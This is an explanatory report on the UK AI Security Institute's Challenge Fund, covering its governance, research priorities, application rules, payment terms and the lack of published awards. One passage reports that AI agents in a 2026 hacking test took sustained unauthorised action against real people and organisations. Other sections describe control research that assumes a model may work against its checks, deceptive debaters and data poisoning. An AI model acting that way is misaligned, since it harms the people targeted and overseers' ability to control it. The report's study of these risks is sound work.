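# The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund

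## What the fund is and who runs it

The Challenge Fund is a £5 million grant scheme for research on the safety and security of artificial intelligence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks, opened it on 5 March 2025. The fund offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project to researchers at universities and non-profits, in the UK and abroad. AISI mainly wanted work on safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing an AI system. Control measures are meant to prevent harm from a system even if the system tries to cause it. Alignment means making a system's goals and actions match what people intend. Societal resilience is the ability of institutions, infrastructure and the public to withstand harm from AI.

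The £5 million figure comes from *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* (2025), the press release in which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced the scheme. The release gives the maximum grant of £200,000 but not the minimum of £50,000, which appears on the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Grants* page and in the official notice on Contracts Finder (2025), a government website that lists public contracts. If AISI spent the full £5 million on grants alone, it could fund 25 projects at the maximum, 100 at the minimum, or 40 at an average of £125,000, the middle of the range. AISI also told applicants that it might add funding or computing power to some projects, case by case, but the *Grants* page gives no amount for this.

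### The Institute and its new name

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce later that year. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The task force became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI safety summit the UK hosted at Bletchley Park, according to the government's biography of Nate Burnikell, who was head of safety at the task force and is now AISI's chief strategy officer.

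Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) describe the background in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy. Before ChatGPT, the government had left AI to existing regulators, who were to take a light touch and focus on how people used the technology rather than on the technology itself. ChatGPT strengthened fears that this would not be enough. The government responded by holding the summit and setting up an institute to monitor the risks, but it held back from regulating the development of the most advanced models. AISI is therefore a research body without a regulator's powers. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model for testing, so it relies on developers' goodwill.

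AISI mostly tests leading AI systems, both before and after release. Its staff also tell policymakers in the UK and allied governments what they find, and do their own research on how to reduce the risks. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that they had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. The AI Security Institute's *About* page, as of mid-2026, lists funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The Challenge Fund equals about 8 per cent of one year's funding.

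The fund opened nineteen days after the Institute changed its name. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State at DSIT, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. DSIT's press release on the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), emphasises chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It announces a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and rules out bias and freedom of speech as subjects for the Institute.

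Accounts differ on how much this changed. Kyle said in the release that the Institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better fit the priorities the team had always had, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, also said that security had been the focus from the start. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* (2025) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on the social effects of data and AI, was disappointed. By the end of the year Beaumont, who was then running AISI, described a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit", which suggests at least some change.

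The Challenge Fund is some evidence of continuity between the old Safety Institute and the renamed one. Two of its four areas, alignment and control, concern harm that an AI system might cause without a criminal or hostile state behind it, which was a central worry of the old institute. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle also cited the 2025 international AI safety report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks will come from the models themselves. The renaming added a team and publicly excluded two subjects, but at least in the grants, it does not seem to have displaced the older technical questions.

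### Who answers for the fund

The notice on Contracts Finder describes the fund as an initiative that AISI delivers on behalf of DSIT. AISI was then a directorate of DSIT, a division of the ministry with no separate legal existence. AISI's researchers set the priorities and worked with applicants, while DSIT paid for the fund from its budget and its ministers answered to Parliament for the result. The junior minister at the launch was Feryal Clark, Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government, who served under Kyle. The government's page for her post lists AISI first among its duties.

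DSIT no longer exists. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government divided DSIT's functions among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists AISI among the things that the Cabinet Office would take over. A separate announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), places AISI in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines No. 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. In October 2026 AISI's home page still described it as a directorate of DSIT. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet does not mention grants that DSIT had already signed. Presumably the Cabinet Office now pays for any Challenge Fund project still running, since it has the Institute.

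Most of the people have changed as well.

| Post | March 2025 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair of AISI | Ian Hogarth | Ian Hogarth | Ian Hogarth, on the latest listing (mid-2026) |
| Director of AISI | Oliver Ilott | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Henry de Zoete |
| Minister responsible for AISI | Feryal Clark | Kanishka Narayan | Kanishka Narayan |
| Parent department | DSIT | DSIT | Cabinet Office |

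Oliver Ilott, the founding director, led AISI when the fund opened. In August 2025 DSIT promoted him to interim director general for AI. The government's page on *Ollie Ilott* lists AISI among his responsibilities in that job, so he remained in its chain of command, one level higher. His successor at AISI was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* (2025) first reported the appointment that October and predicted that it would reinforce the focus on national security. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, went further and interpreted it as a step away from safety. Beaumont signed AISI's review of 2025 as "Director", though AISI listed him as interim director throughout his time in the post.

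He went back to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete replaced him, as UKTN reported in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete led the UK's AI strategy as the Prime Minister's adviser in 2023 and 2024, which included setting up the Institute, according to the government's biography, *Henry De Zoete*. He was still in post on 30 November 2026, when he and Burnikell wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as AISI's directors. Ilott moved to the centre of government to lead its new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

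Clark left her ministerial post in 2025, and Kanishka Narayan became the minister responsible for AISI that September. He kept that responsibility when the departments changed. The biography *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists him as Minister of State for AI since 20 July 2026, with AISI under the Cabinet Office part of his role.

It is a little less certain that Hogarth is still chair. AISI's *About* page named him as chair in mid-2026, before the move out of DSIT. In September the government appointed Jade Leung, until then AISI's chief technology officer, as vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), does not name the chair.

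### The case that the government made

In the launch release, the government made a mostly economic case for the fund. It argued that people and businesses hesitate to use AI they do not trust, so research that makes AI more secure would increase trust and adoption, which would raise productivity and growth. Clark spoke of "removing barriers to adoption" and of protecting critical infrastructure. The government also cited national security, with misuse of AI as the main example, and linked these arguments to the Plan for Change, the Labour government's programme.

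In the same release, Hogarth said that alignment and human oversight were two of the main open questions in technical AI safety, and that the fund would build up evidence on them. His argument did not rely on growth or adoption.

The two arguments can support the same grants but imply different standards for a good result. Suppose a funded team shows that a widely used safeguard is easy to break. On Hogarth's view, the money was well spent because the weakness is now known. On the government's view, the finding helps only once a developer has fixed the problem, and until then it may well lower public confidence. The release doesn't address this difference. It also makes a large leap, without evidence, from £5 million of research to wider use of AI across a national economy.

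Hogarth's questions were still open at the end of 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI said that November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. It would be unfair to hold that against a fund of this size, but the statement is an example of honest findings that do little for public confidence.

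In its launch release, DSIT called the Challenge Fund the "first grant fund created under the AI Security Institute", but the organisation had given grants before. On its *Grants* page, the Institute names the Systemic Safety Grants as the first grant scheme it delivered, and the government had announced those at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. DSIT's claim and the Institute's are both true only if "AI Security Institute" means the body under its new name, which was less than three weeks old when DSIT made the claim.

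### Why a government laboratory pays outsiders

On its *Grants* page, AISI gives three aims for spending the £5 million outside the institute rather than on its own researchers: to stimulate good research in its strategic areas, to fund novel projects, and to "bridge the gap" between itself, researchers and academia. These aims make sense for AISI, but the page sets no targets, so nobody can tell from the aims alone whether the fund has succeeded.

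AISI's staff of a hundred or so must test each new model as it appears, so they will have more unsolved problems than they can work on. According to the notice on Contracts Finder, the money is for experts to address gaps that AISI has identified in its priority areas. In his review, Beaumont counted grants as investment in a wider field because no single organisation could solve AI security.

AISI asked applicants for research that would not happen without its money. Much of that work will be too speculative for a company and too new for an ordinary funder, and some of it will fail. A failed grant costs AISI at most £200,000 and leaves it no permanent posts to fund, so a grant is a fairly cheap way to try an idea.

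Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that AISI has been good at bringing technical talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector. But many researchers will not leave a university post or move country for a civil service job, and a grant lets AISI work with them where they are. AISI also offered grantees time with its own experts and the prospect that their results would feed into its tests of real models and its policy advice.

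Funding outside researchers may have another advantage, which AISI does not list. AISI's testing depends on access that companies can withdraw, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this arrangement has come under threat. Academics don't need such permission to study openly available models, so good links to universities would leave AISI with a source of evidence if a developer stopped cooperating. But outside researchers usually cannot access the unreleased models that AISI sees, so grants are a poor substitute for AISI's own testing on questions about how the newest systems behave.

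## The research it set out to fund

AISI described the research it wanted in a document on its priority areas, which it revised in June 2025. Neither version is easy to find now, but AISI's other publications from that time make most of its interests clear. The best guide to the first version is AISI's blog post of 11 March 2025, *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, which mentions the fund and lists open questions. The best guide to the revised version is AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025.

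In the March post, AISI argued that AI systems were gaining abilities faster than researchers were learning to make them safe. It was mainly concerned with people misusing AI, which safeguards address, and with developers losing control of it, which control and alignment address. AISI published its questions on societal resilience later.

### Safeguards

A company that runs a model on its own servers can protect it by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use as it happens, restricting the most capable versions to vetted customers, and quickly fixing weaknesses that people find. AISI wanted research on all of these, as well as on threats from insiders and on fine-tuning services, which let customers train a company's model further.

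AISI had reason to think that existing safeguards were weak. Its researchers had built AgentHarm to test whether AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks) refuse harmful requests. According to the Research Agenda, leading models often complied even when nobody had tried to trick them, and remained competent when they did.

Some attacks come from a third party rather than the user. An attacker can plant material in a model's training data (data poisoning) or hide instructions in content that an AI agent will read, such as a web page (prompt injection). AISI asked for better defences against both. An October 2025 study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, listed in AISI's blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*, suggested that data poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed.

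Open-weight models are harder still to protect. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run a copy without monitoring or vetting and train it to stop refusing requests. In May 2025 AISI was still trying to find out whether any workable solution existed. One candidate is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. A team with a Challenge Fund grant could train two small models, one without any material on a narrow hazardous subject, and compare how well they answer questions on that subject and on others. The team could then measure how much further training it takes to teach the filtered model the missing material. AISI later did related work on open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that filtering was effective and selective, but that fine-tuning might undo the protection.

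### Control

AISI pointed out in the March post that safeguards against misuse are not designed to withstand a model that deliberately works against them. Control researchers assume that a model may do this and look for restrictions and checks that would still work. To test these measures, a red team (people who play the adversary) uses a stand-in model to simulate what a hostile one might do.

AISI wanted these tests to be more realistic, and it wanted control measures that would still work on more capable and independent systems. In the Research Agenda, it judged that leading developers had only minimal measures, which were arguably enough for the models of 2025 but would not be enough for much more capable ones. It was most concerned about AI that works inside AI companies with access to sensitive code and infrastructure.

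AISI also asked how well people can check an AI system's work. Some control schemes rely on a person to review whatever an automated monitor flags, but earlier studies had mostly used language models in place of human reviewers. This research would suit a university team because it would not require access to any unreleased model. The team could recruit professional programmers, give them AI-written code with a few planted faults, and measure how many faults they catch in ten minutes and in an hour.

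The risk has become less hypothetical since the fund opened. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations, without permission, during a routine test of hacking ability. In October it published an analysis of why the model involved, Mythos 5, had done so. The incident supports AISI's decision to fund control research early. It also suggests that the research is hard to put into practice, since AISI had its own control team.

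### Alignment

AISI expected control to become unreliable eventually, because people would no longer be able to check what the most capable systems were doing. Such systems would have to be safe without constant checking. In *Our priority research areas*, written for its later Alignment Project, AISI asked how to design systems that do not attempt harmful actions in the first place.

The March post has a long list of alignment questions. The best known is how people can reward good behaviour when the work is too complex for them to judge efficiently, a problem called scalable oversight. Another is how researchers can know that the errors left after training, even if rare, don't form a pattern that would work against human intentions. AISI also asked how to get an AI assistant to do its best when helping people supervise another system, how to test alignment methods without human-labelled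 answers, and which parts of alignment research AI could safely do.

By May AISI had settled on honesty as its own starting point. It reasoned that a deceptive system could hide anything relevant to its safety, and that an honest one could help with the rest of alignment research with little risk of sabotage. AISI hoped to support claims of honesty with what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a system has a certain property if its training has converged, meaning it has settled into a stable result. Researchers need separate evidence that training does converge.

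One method AISI wanted to improve is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. But a dishonest debater may be able to produce an "obfuscated" argument, whose flaw is too hard to find. In the version AISI cites, the time needed to produce the argument grows polynomially with the size of the problem, while the time an honest opponent needs to refute it grows exponentially. For example, if the first grew as n² and the second as 2ⁿ, then at n = 50 the dishonest debater would need 2,500 steps and the honest one about a quadrillion.

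AISI's open questions included how often this would happen with real models. A grant could pay for an experiment in which language models debate questions with known answers before judges who cannot see the source material. The researchers would compare the judges' accuracy with and without the debate, and count how often a false answer won because nobody could find the flaw in the argument for it.

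Theoretical work of this kind fits AISI's account of the fund better than the government's. DSIT said in its press release, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, that the grants would go to applicants with "clear, tangible security solutions", which are very different from a theorem about debate. Anyone who read only the press release could reasonably have concluded that theoretical work was unwelcome, even though AISI was asking for it.

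### Societal resilience

AISI published little about societal resilience at the launch. DSIT's release mentioned failures or misuse of AI in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. In a news story summarising the fund's original guide, UKAuthority described the aim as building resilience into systems and infrastructure. In May AISI called societal resilience a new research activity for 2025. It saw the basic problem as a lack of evidence about how businesses, public bodies and individuals were using AI, which left the government unable to tell which risks were growing.

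AISI gave more detail that summer in the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, which names four topics that it was studying and funding through the Challenge Fund:

- **Critical overreliance:** people who run energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications networks could come to depend on AI for critical decisions, with accidents or widespread failures as a result.
- **Emotional dependence:** AI companions and other humanlike systems could manipulate users or foster unhealthy attachment, especially among young and vulnerable people.
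- **Fraud and crime:** criminals already use AI to make scams more convincing and to run more of them.
- **Financial instability:** AI agents that respond to one another in financial markets could make prices more volatile and cause a crash.

AISI chose these topics because current or near-term systems could cause serious harm in each, and because it thought it could track and reduce that harm. For the last topic, a team of economists and computer scientists could simulate a market in which most trading agents run on the same language model. They could give the agents the same bad news, see whether they sell together more often than agents built on different models, and test whether a temporary trading halt limits the damage.

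AISI published the post between 17 July and 7 August 2025, judging by its place in the blog index, and the call closed on 1 August, according to the notice on Contracts Finder. Researchers in this area therefore had about two weeks at most to act on the post's list, unless the revised priorities document already included it.

### The June revision

AISI announced the revised document in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, three months after the launch, along with changes to payment and guidance on costs. It said the new version was closer to the Research Agenda but did not say what had changed. The four areas probably stayed the same, since UKAuthority found them in the original guide and all four have sections in the agenda.

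The differences between the March post and the agenda give some idea of what else AISI may have changed. The questions on control are much the same in both, and the passage on third-party attacks is nearly identical. The alignment section is narrower in the agenda and emphasises honesty, though AISI expected to broaden it again. Societal resilience in the agenda is much broader than the infrastructure failures that DSIT had stressed at the launch, and includes changes in the labour market and the mass spread of AI-generated content. If the revised priorities followed the agenda closely, they would have changed most for applicants in alignment and societal resilience. Anyone who applied in the first three months had worked from the older version.

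The agenda was useful to applicants, but it was mostly a plan for AISI's own teams. Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, said in *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), an article by the technology trade association techUK, that AISI wanted to "galvanise other research bodies". Yet AISI described its lists of questions as samples, and it left its work on dual-use science (scientific abilities that people could also use to cause harm) out of the agenda. An applicant could not easily tell whether AISI wanted outsiders to take on the listed questions or other work that its own staff had no time for.

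AISI also welcomed proposals outside the four areas, on innovative topics relevant to safe and secure AI, according to its *Grants* page. A team could therefore have proposed better statistical methods for testing models, a topic with its own section in the agenda. But proposals had to fit AISI's remit, and ministers had just publicly excluded bias and freedom of speech from it.

### Whether the turn to security left civil society out

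Critics had objected to that exclusion before the fund opened. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had said the Institute would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that the government was not addressing harms it had promised to tackle through the Institute. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a downgrade of ethics. He feared that the largest internet platforms would decide what data AI companies train on, without democratic debate.

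Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, adds that the Institute had previously invited grant applications on AI that manipulates public opinion or reinforces bias in transport and emergency services. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the move from safety to security excluded civil society's concerns and made it harder for affected people to contest decisions. The claim about contesting decisions seems overstated, since the Institute is a research body and cannot regulate anyone. Still, its choice of what to study affects what evidence ministers have, and people whose problems it does not study will find it harder to make their case.

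In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) said DSIT was working on bias elsewhere, through its AI assurance work and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination. That answers Birtwistle's question about whether any plan remained, but not his objection to removing the subject from AISI, where the government had concentrated its technical expertise on advanced models.

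The Challenge Fund disproves the broadest form of the criticism. Meyer wrote in February that the Institute was no longer watching societal risks and no longer seemed to focus on AI escaping human control. Within a month, the Institute was offering money for research on both. The societal risks included emotional dependence on chatbots, and the Institute said it was also interested in AI's effects on jobs, education, healthcare and justice. Its own staff continued to study political persuasion and the information that chatbots give voters.

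The narrower criticism still stands, because none of AISI's published questions on societal resilience concerns bias or discrimination. A project on AI in the courts might have qualified if it studied the effects of judges relying on faulty output, but one on whether the output treats ethnic groups differently would have fallen under the exclusion. AISI also favoured work on severe or widespread harms, and discrimination often affects people one decision at a time. On its *Grants* page, AISI reserved none of the £5 million for societal resilience, so including the area did not guarantee it much funding.

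Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, raised a different concern in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. She warned that a body working in the name of security might give military AI only superficial scrutiny and approve it too early. She wanted evaluations independent of industry partnerships. Military use was not among the fund's priorities, but the fund could pay academics to study some of the weaknesses that concerned her, since attackers could also use data poisoning or prompt injection against defence systems.

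## Who could apply, and how proposals were chosen and paid for

AISI invited applications from researchers at academic institutions and non-profits in any country, but not from companies. The terms on its *Grants* page limited the call to people based at eligible organisations, so anyone working alone needed a host organisation, although the same page and DSIT's press release both promised money to "researchers worldwide". *AISI Challenge Fund*, an entry on the research funding site My Research Connect, lists research institutions as eligible along with universities.

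AISI put the exact definitions in an application pack, which is now hard to find, as are the fund's clarification questions and cost guidance. The closest substitutes are AISI's documents for the Alignment Project, a larger scheme it opened on 30 July 2025. AISI seems to have adapted these from the Challenge Fund's documents. AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) includes a question about whether rejected applicants can reuse an old proposal "for the Challenge Fund", where AISI evidently meant the Alignment Project. The two schemes' payment terms are also almost word for word the same. The Alignment Project documents are therefore a good guide to the Challenge Fund's rules, but some rules may have differed because the Alignment Project had several funders and accepted companies.

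To apply to the Alignment Project as an academic institution, an organisation had to be eligible for money from its country's main research funder, such as the Research Councils in the UK or the National Science Foundation in the US. A non-profit had to be a registered legal entity that worked for public benefit, such as a UK charity. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the organisation throughout the grant, so most PhD students could only be collaborators. Nationality did not matter. AISI checked each organisation's legal registration and finances, and rejected any that looked unstable or posed a risk of fraud.

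The Subsidy Control Act 2022, the UK law on public subsidies, also limited organisations that sold goods or services to £315,000 in small subsidies over three financial years. Universities and charities were generally exempt, but a research body that sold AI models might not be. The Act covers public subsidies in general, so the Challenge Fund presumably had a similar rule.

DSIT's procurement notice contradicted the fund's rules. On Contracts Finder, DSIT marked the call as suitable for small and medium-sized enterprises and unsuitable for voluntary, community and social enterprises, a group that includes charities. In fact, a charity could apply and a small company could not. DSIT used the same marking in a second notice on Contracts Finder (2025), dated 3 July. The data file for that notice, Contracts Finder's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* (2025), has the same two settings, although it correctly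 lists "Rest of the World" among the places where the work could happen. The markings were probably a clerical mistake, because the government uses the site mainly to buy things and its form covers types of supplier rather than types of grantee. Still, a charity that believed the notice would have concluded that it could not apply.

### From expression of interest to progress reports

Suppose a small charity wanted £120,000 to spend a year on the control study suggested earlier, which would measure how often programmers catch faults planted in AI-written code.

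The charity would have started on the government's Apply for a Grant website, where it had to complete an eligibility statement and an expression of interest. AISI used these to check that the applicant qualified and that the idea was worth developing. The form was probably short, judging by AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, which allowed 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, 500 for the deliverables and timeline, and 200 to justify the budget. The guidance also asked for up to five earlier pieces of relevant work by the team.

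If AISI shortlisted the charity, it would assign one of its researchers as a Research Sponsor to help turn the idea into a full application. In the Alignment Project, sponsors commented on the scope, methods, risks and budget, and made a final check before submission. For the study of programmers, a sponsor might have pointed out that the planted faults were too easy to find, or that AISI's control team needed results for a different kind of code.

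AISI did not say on its *Grants* page who made the final decision. For the Alignment Project, it used a panel that excluded the sponsors, to avoid what it called "advocacy bias". This was sensible, because a researcher who has spent weeks improving a proposal will usually want it to win. The sponsors still had some influence, because they had reviewed the expressions of interest and so helped decide which proposals reached the panel. Rejected applicants got no individual feedback but could try again with a revised proposal. AISI also invited people to reapply to the Challenge Fund.

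A successful charity would then sign a grant funding agreement and hold a kick-off meeting with AISI within two weeks. After that it had to report its progress against financial and non-financial measures and meet AISI regularly. The agreement set out the details. The Alignment Project's agreement was not negotiable, and some of its terms were fairly demanding:

- The grantee owned any intellectual property from the project, but the funders got a free worldwide licence to use it and to license it to others.
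- If the grantee could not finish the project, the funders could stop paying or ask for part of the money back.
- If the lead researcher moved to another university, the agreement ended.
- The grantee had to submit a final report, which the AI Security Institute would compare with the agreed outcomes.

Besides money, AISI's most definite offer was the sponsor's advice. AISI did not guarantee extra computing power, so a team whose experiment needed a lot of it would have been wise to budget for it.

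### What AISI looked for

AISI published three main criteria for the Challenge Fund. A proposal had to fit AISI's remit, show a clear path to impact, and offer research that would not happen without the grant. AISI gave no weights or scores for the criteria on its *Grants* page. Because it "particularly" welcomed work in its priority areas, a proposal on another subject probably needed a stronger case.

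The charity's study would have met the first two criteria fairly easily, because it concerned a method that AI companies might use to supervise their systems, and AISI could apply the results in its own research. The last criterion is harder to judge, because only the applicant knows what it would do without the money. A charity with no other research income could make a convincing case. A large university laboratory might have been able to fund the same study from another grant, and AISI had no easy way to find out.

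DSIT and AISI also described this last criterion differently. AISI wrote as if every proposal had to show that it depended on the grant, whereas DSIT said in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* that it would assess proposals on their potential impact and give priority to those that depended on the grant.

For the Alignment Project, AISI divided its assessment into five questions:

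- **Relevance:** does the proposal address the scheme's research priorities?
- **Feasibility:** can the team reach its goals with the time and money it asks for?
- **Innovation:** does the work go beyond small improvements to what exists?
- **Actionability:** will it produce something that others can use?
- **Capacity:** do the people have the skills and record to do it?

A proposal had to pass all five criteria. None of them directly addressed whether the research would happen anyway. The AI Security Institute (AISI) expected applicants to explain in the 200-word budget section why they needed its help, and it allowed other funding if they declared it. If AISI judged Challenge Fund proposals the same way, the requirement may have mattered less in practice than DSIT's release implied.

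### The timetable

In early June 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page listed a timeline of 8 to 10 weeks from expression of interest to decision. AISI planned to review the expression of interest in two to four weeks. The applicant and the Research Sponsor then typically had two weeks to prepare the full application, and AISI planned to decide within four weeks of receiving it.

In the press release, DSIT promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks of the launch, by 28 May. At the pace AISI gave in June, a team would have had to apply by 19 March to be sure of an answer by then. If AISI took only eight weeks, the team could have applied as late as 2 April. The call stayed open until August, so the promise can only have covered the earliest applicants.

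The AI Security Institute announced the June changes in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. It said that potential applicants had suggested how to make the programme "clearer, faster, and more accessible". The changes it listed covered payment, costs and research priorities, but not how long decisions took.

The full application was the most hurried step. The charity would have had about two weeks to revise its methods, write a full proposal and prepare a detailed budget. A university team would often also have needed approval from its finance and legal staff. AISI may have concluded that this was too tight, since it planned three to four weeks for the same step in the Alignment Project.

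### Costs and payment

AISI published guidance on costs in June because, it said, budgets had often confused applicants. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* is the best indication of what that guidance contained. Under the Alignment Project's rules, the funders paid all of a project's eligible costs, which included staff, materials and small equipment, software and data licences, cloud computing, and travel.

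They also covered overheads, which are general running costs such as rent and administration. An organisation could claim 20 per cent of its labour costs with no further paperwork, or calculate its actual overheads and have AISI check them. If the charity spent £80,000 on labour, it could add £16,000 for overheads under the simpler option. That would leave £24,000 of its £120,000 for equipment, computing and travel. An organisation whose overheads exceeded 20 per cent of its labour costs had a reason to calculate them, but this would slow its application.

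The rules excluded training, large purchases for long-term use, lobbying, and money set aside for unexpected costs. AISI excluded training and long-term purchases partly because it expected Alignment Project teams to finish in four to six months. Its *Grants* page gave no standard length for Challenge Fund projects, so those two exclusions may have been less strict for the Challenge Fund.

Researchers abroad also bore a currency risk under the Alignment Project's rules. They had to convert their budgets into pounds at the exchange rate on the day they applied, and AISI paid them in pounds. If the pound then fell by 5 per cent against the dollar, an American team with a £120,000 grant would be about £6,000 short. Because applicants could not budget for unexpected costs, the team could do little to prepare for this.

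Payment timing mattered more to small organisations than any of these rules. At first AISI planned to pay grantees only when their projects ended. In June it switched to paying each month for work already done, provided the grantee had reported on its milestones. AISI said it made the change to ease cash flow, particularly for smaller organisations.

If the charity's study cost £10,000 a month for twelve months, the original terms would have required the charity to spend the full £120,000 before it received anything, and then to wait for AISI to process the payment. Few small charities have that much in reserve, and those that do may not be free to spend it on one project.

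If AISI paid monthly, 30 days after each month-end report, the charity would spend £10,000 a month for two months before the first payment arrived. Each payment would then cover the next month's spending, so the charity would never be more than £20,000 out of pocket. If it borrowed the money at 8 per cent a year, the interest over the twelve months would fall from about £4,800 to about £1,100.

Some risk remained, because the payments depended on milestones. If trouble recruiting programmers delayed the charity's first payment by two months, it would have spent £40,000 before the money arrived. AISI would consider making one payment in advance, which could have covered the whole gap, but only in exceptional circumstances, so an organisation with no reserves would still have had to ask for an exception.

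A university can usually cover a researcher's salary for a year while it waits for a grant, so the original terms favoured universities over small non-profits even though both were eligible. The change removed most of that advantage, but it applied for only about the last eight of the roughly 21 weeks that the call was open.

### The closing date

The call closed at 11:59am on 1 August 2025. DSIT seems to have originally planned to keep it open until the following spring. TenderBase's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* (2025), a copy of the official notice made ten days after the launch, gives the deadline as 31 March 2026. TenderBase is not very reliable here, since it lists the wrong buyer and value for the grant, but Stotles' *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*, another company's copy from the first days of the call, also has it closing "in a year". The official notices still give 1 April 2026 as both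 the start and end of the contract, which makes little sense for a research project but would make sense as a placeholder for the day after the old deadline.

If so, DSIT brought the deadline forward by eight months. Applicants had at least four weeks' warning, because the notice of 3 July included the new date. They may not have had much more, because AISI encouraged people to apply or reapply in a June announcement that gave no deadline. AISI doesn't seem to have explained the change in public, but it opened the Alignment Project two days before the Challenge Fund closed and encouraged rejected Challenge Fund applicants to try there.

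## The awards and the Institute's other grant schemes

By early June 2025, three months after its launch, the Challenge Fund had received more than a hundred applications from the UK and abroad, according to the AI Security Institute's June update. The update did not name any successful applicants, although DSIT had promised to announce the first by 28 May.

Searches of the web, news and research papers found no official list of grantees and no award confirmed by AISI or a recipient. A list may still exist, as the searches did not cover DSIT's grants register, where individual awards are most likely to appear. Some universities may also choose not to publicise a grant of this size. It is unclear who received the money, how much of the £5 million AISI spent, and what the projects found.

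The official notice on Contracts Finder records no award, although DSIT last edited it on 27 October 2025, when AISI should have decided on every application. At the pace AISI gave in June, a team that applied on the last day would have had an answer by 10 October. The notice's status is "closed", which on that site can mean either that the department is still considering applicants or that nobody suitable applied. DSIT may never have intended to record grants on a site meant mainly for purchases.

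In its summer 2025 post on societal resilience, AISI wrote about topics it was funding through the Challenge Fund. That could mean grants it had already made or grants it hoped to make.

A research paper that thanks AISI was not necessarily funded by the Challenge Fund. AISI opened three grant schemes in less than a year, and its staff also work with outside researchers, so a general acknowledgement could refer to any of the schemes or to that work. Only a paper that named the Challenge Fund would be good evidence of a grant from it, and none has been found.

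AISI has published much more about its other two schemes, the Systemic Safety Grants and the Alignment Project.

### The Systemic Safety Grants

The government announced up to £8.5 million for this scheme at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Computer Weekly reported that the money would go to research on protecting society from dangers such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, AISI's early description of the scheme, argued that AI's risks depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as on the model itself. For example, a hospital could buy a well-tested model and still harm patients if its doctors stopped checking the output.

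AISI planned to start with about 20 small exploratory grants and to invite larger bids later. It ran the scheme with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder. The call was open for six weeks and closed on 26 November 2024, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024), a notice on a business advice site for Northern Ireland. Businesses, universities and non-profits could apply. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) explains that the grants were for organisations based in the UK, which could bring in partners from abroad.

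The Challenge Fund received more than 300 applications. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes the assessment, which was led by two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, then assessed those for merit and potential impact. AISI chose the final 20 projects.

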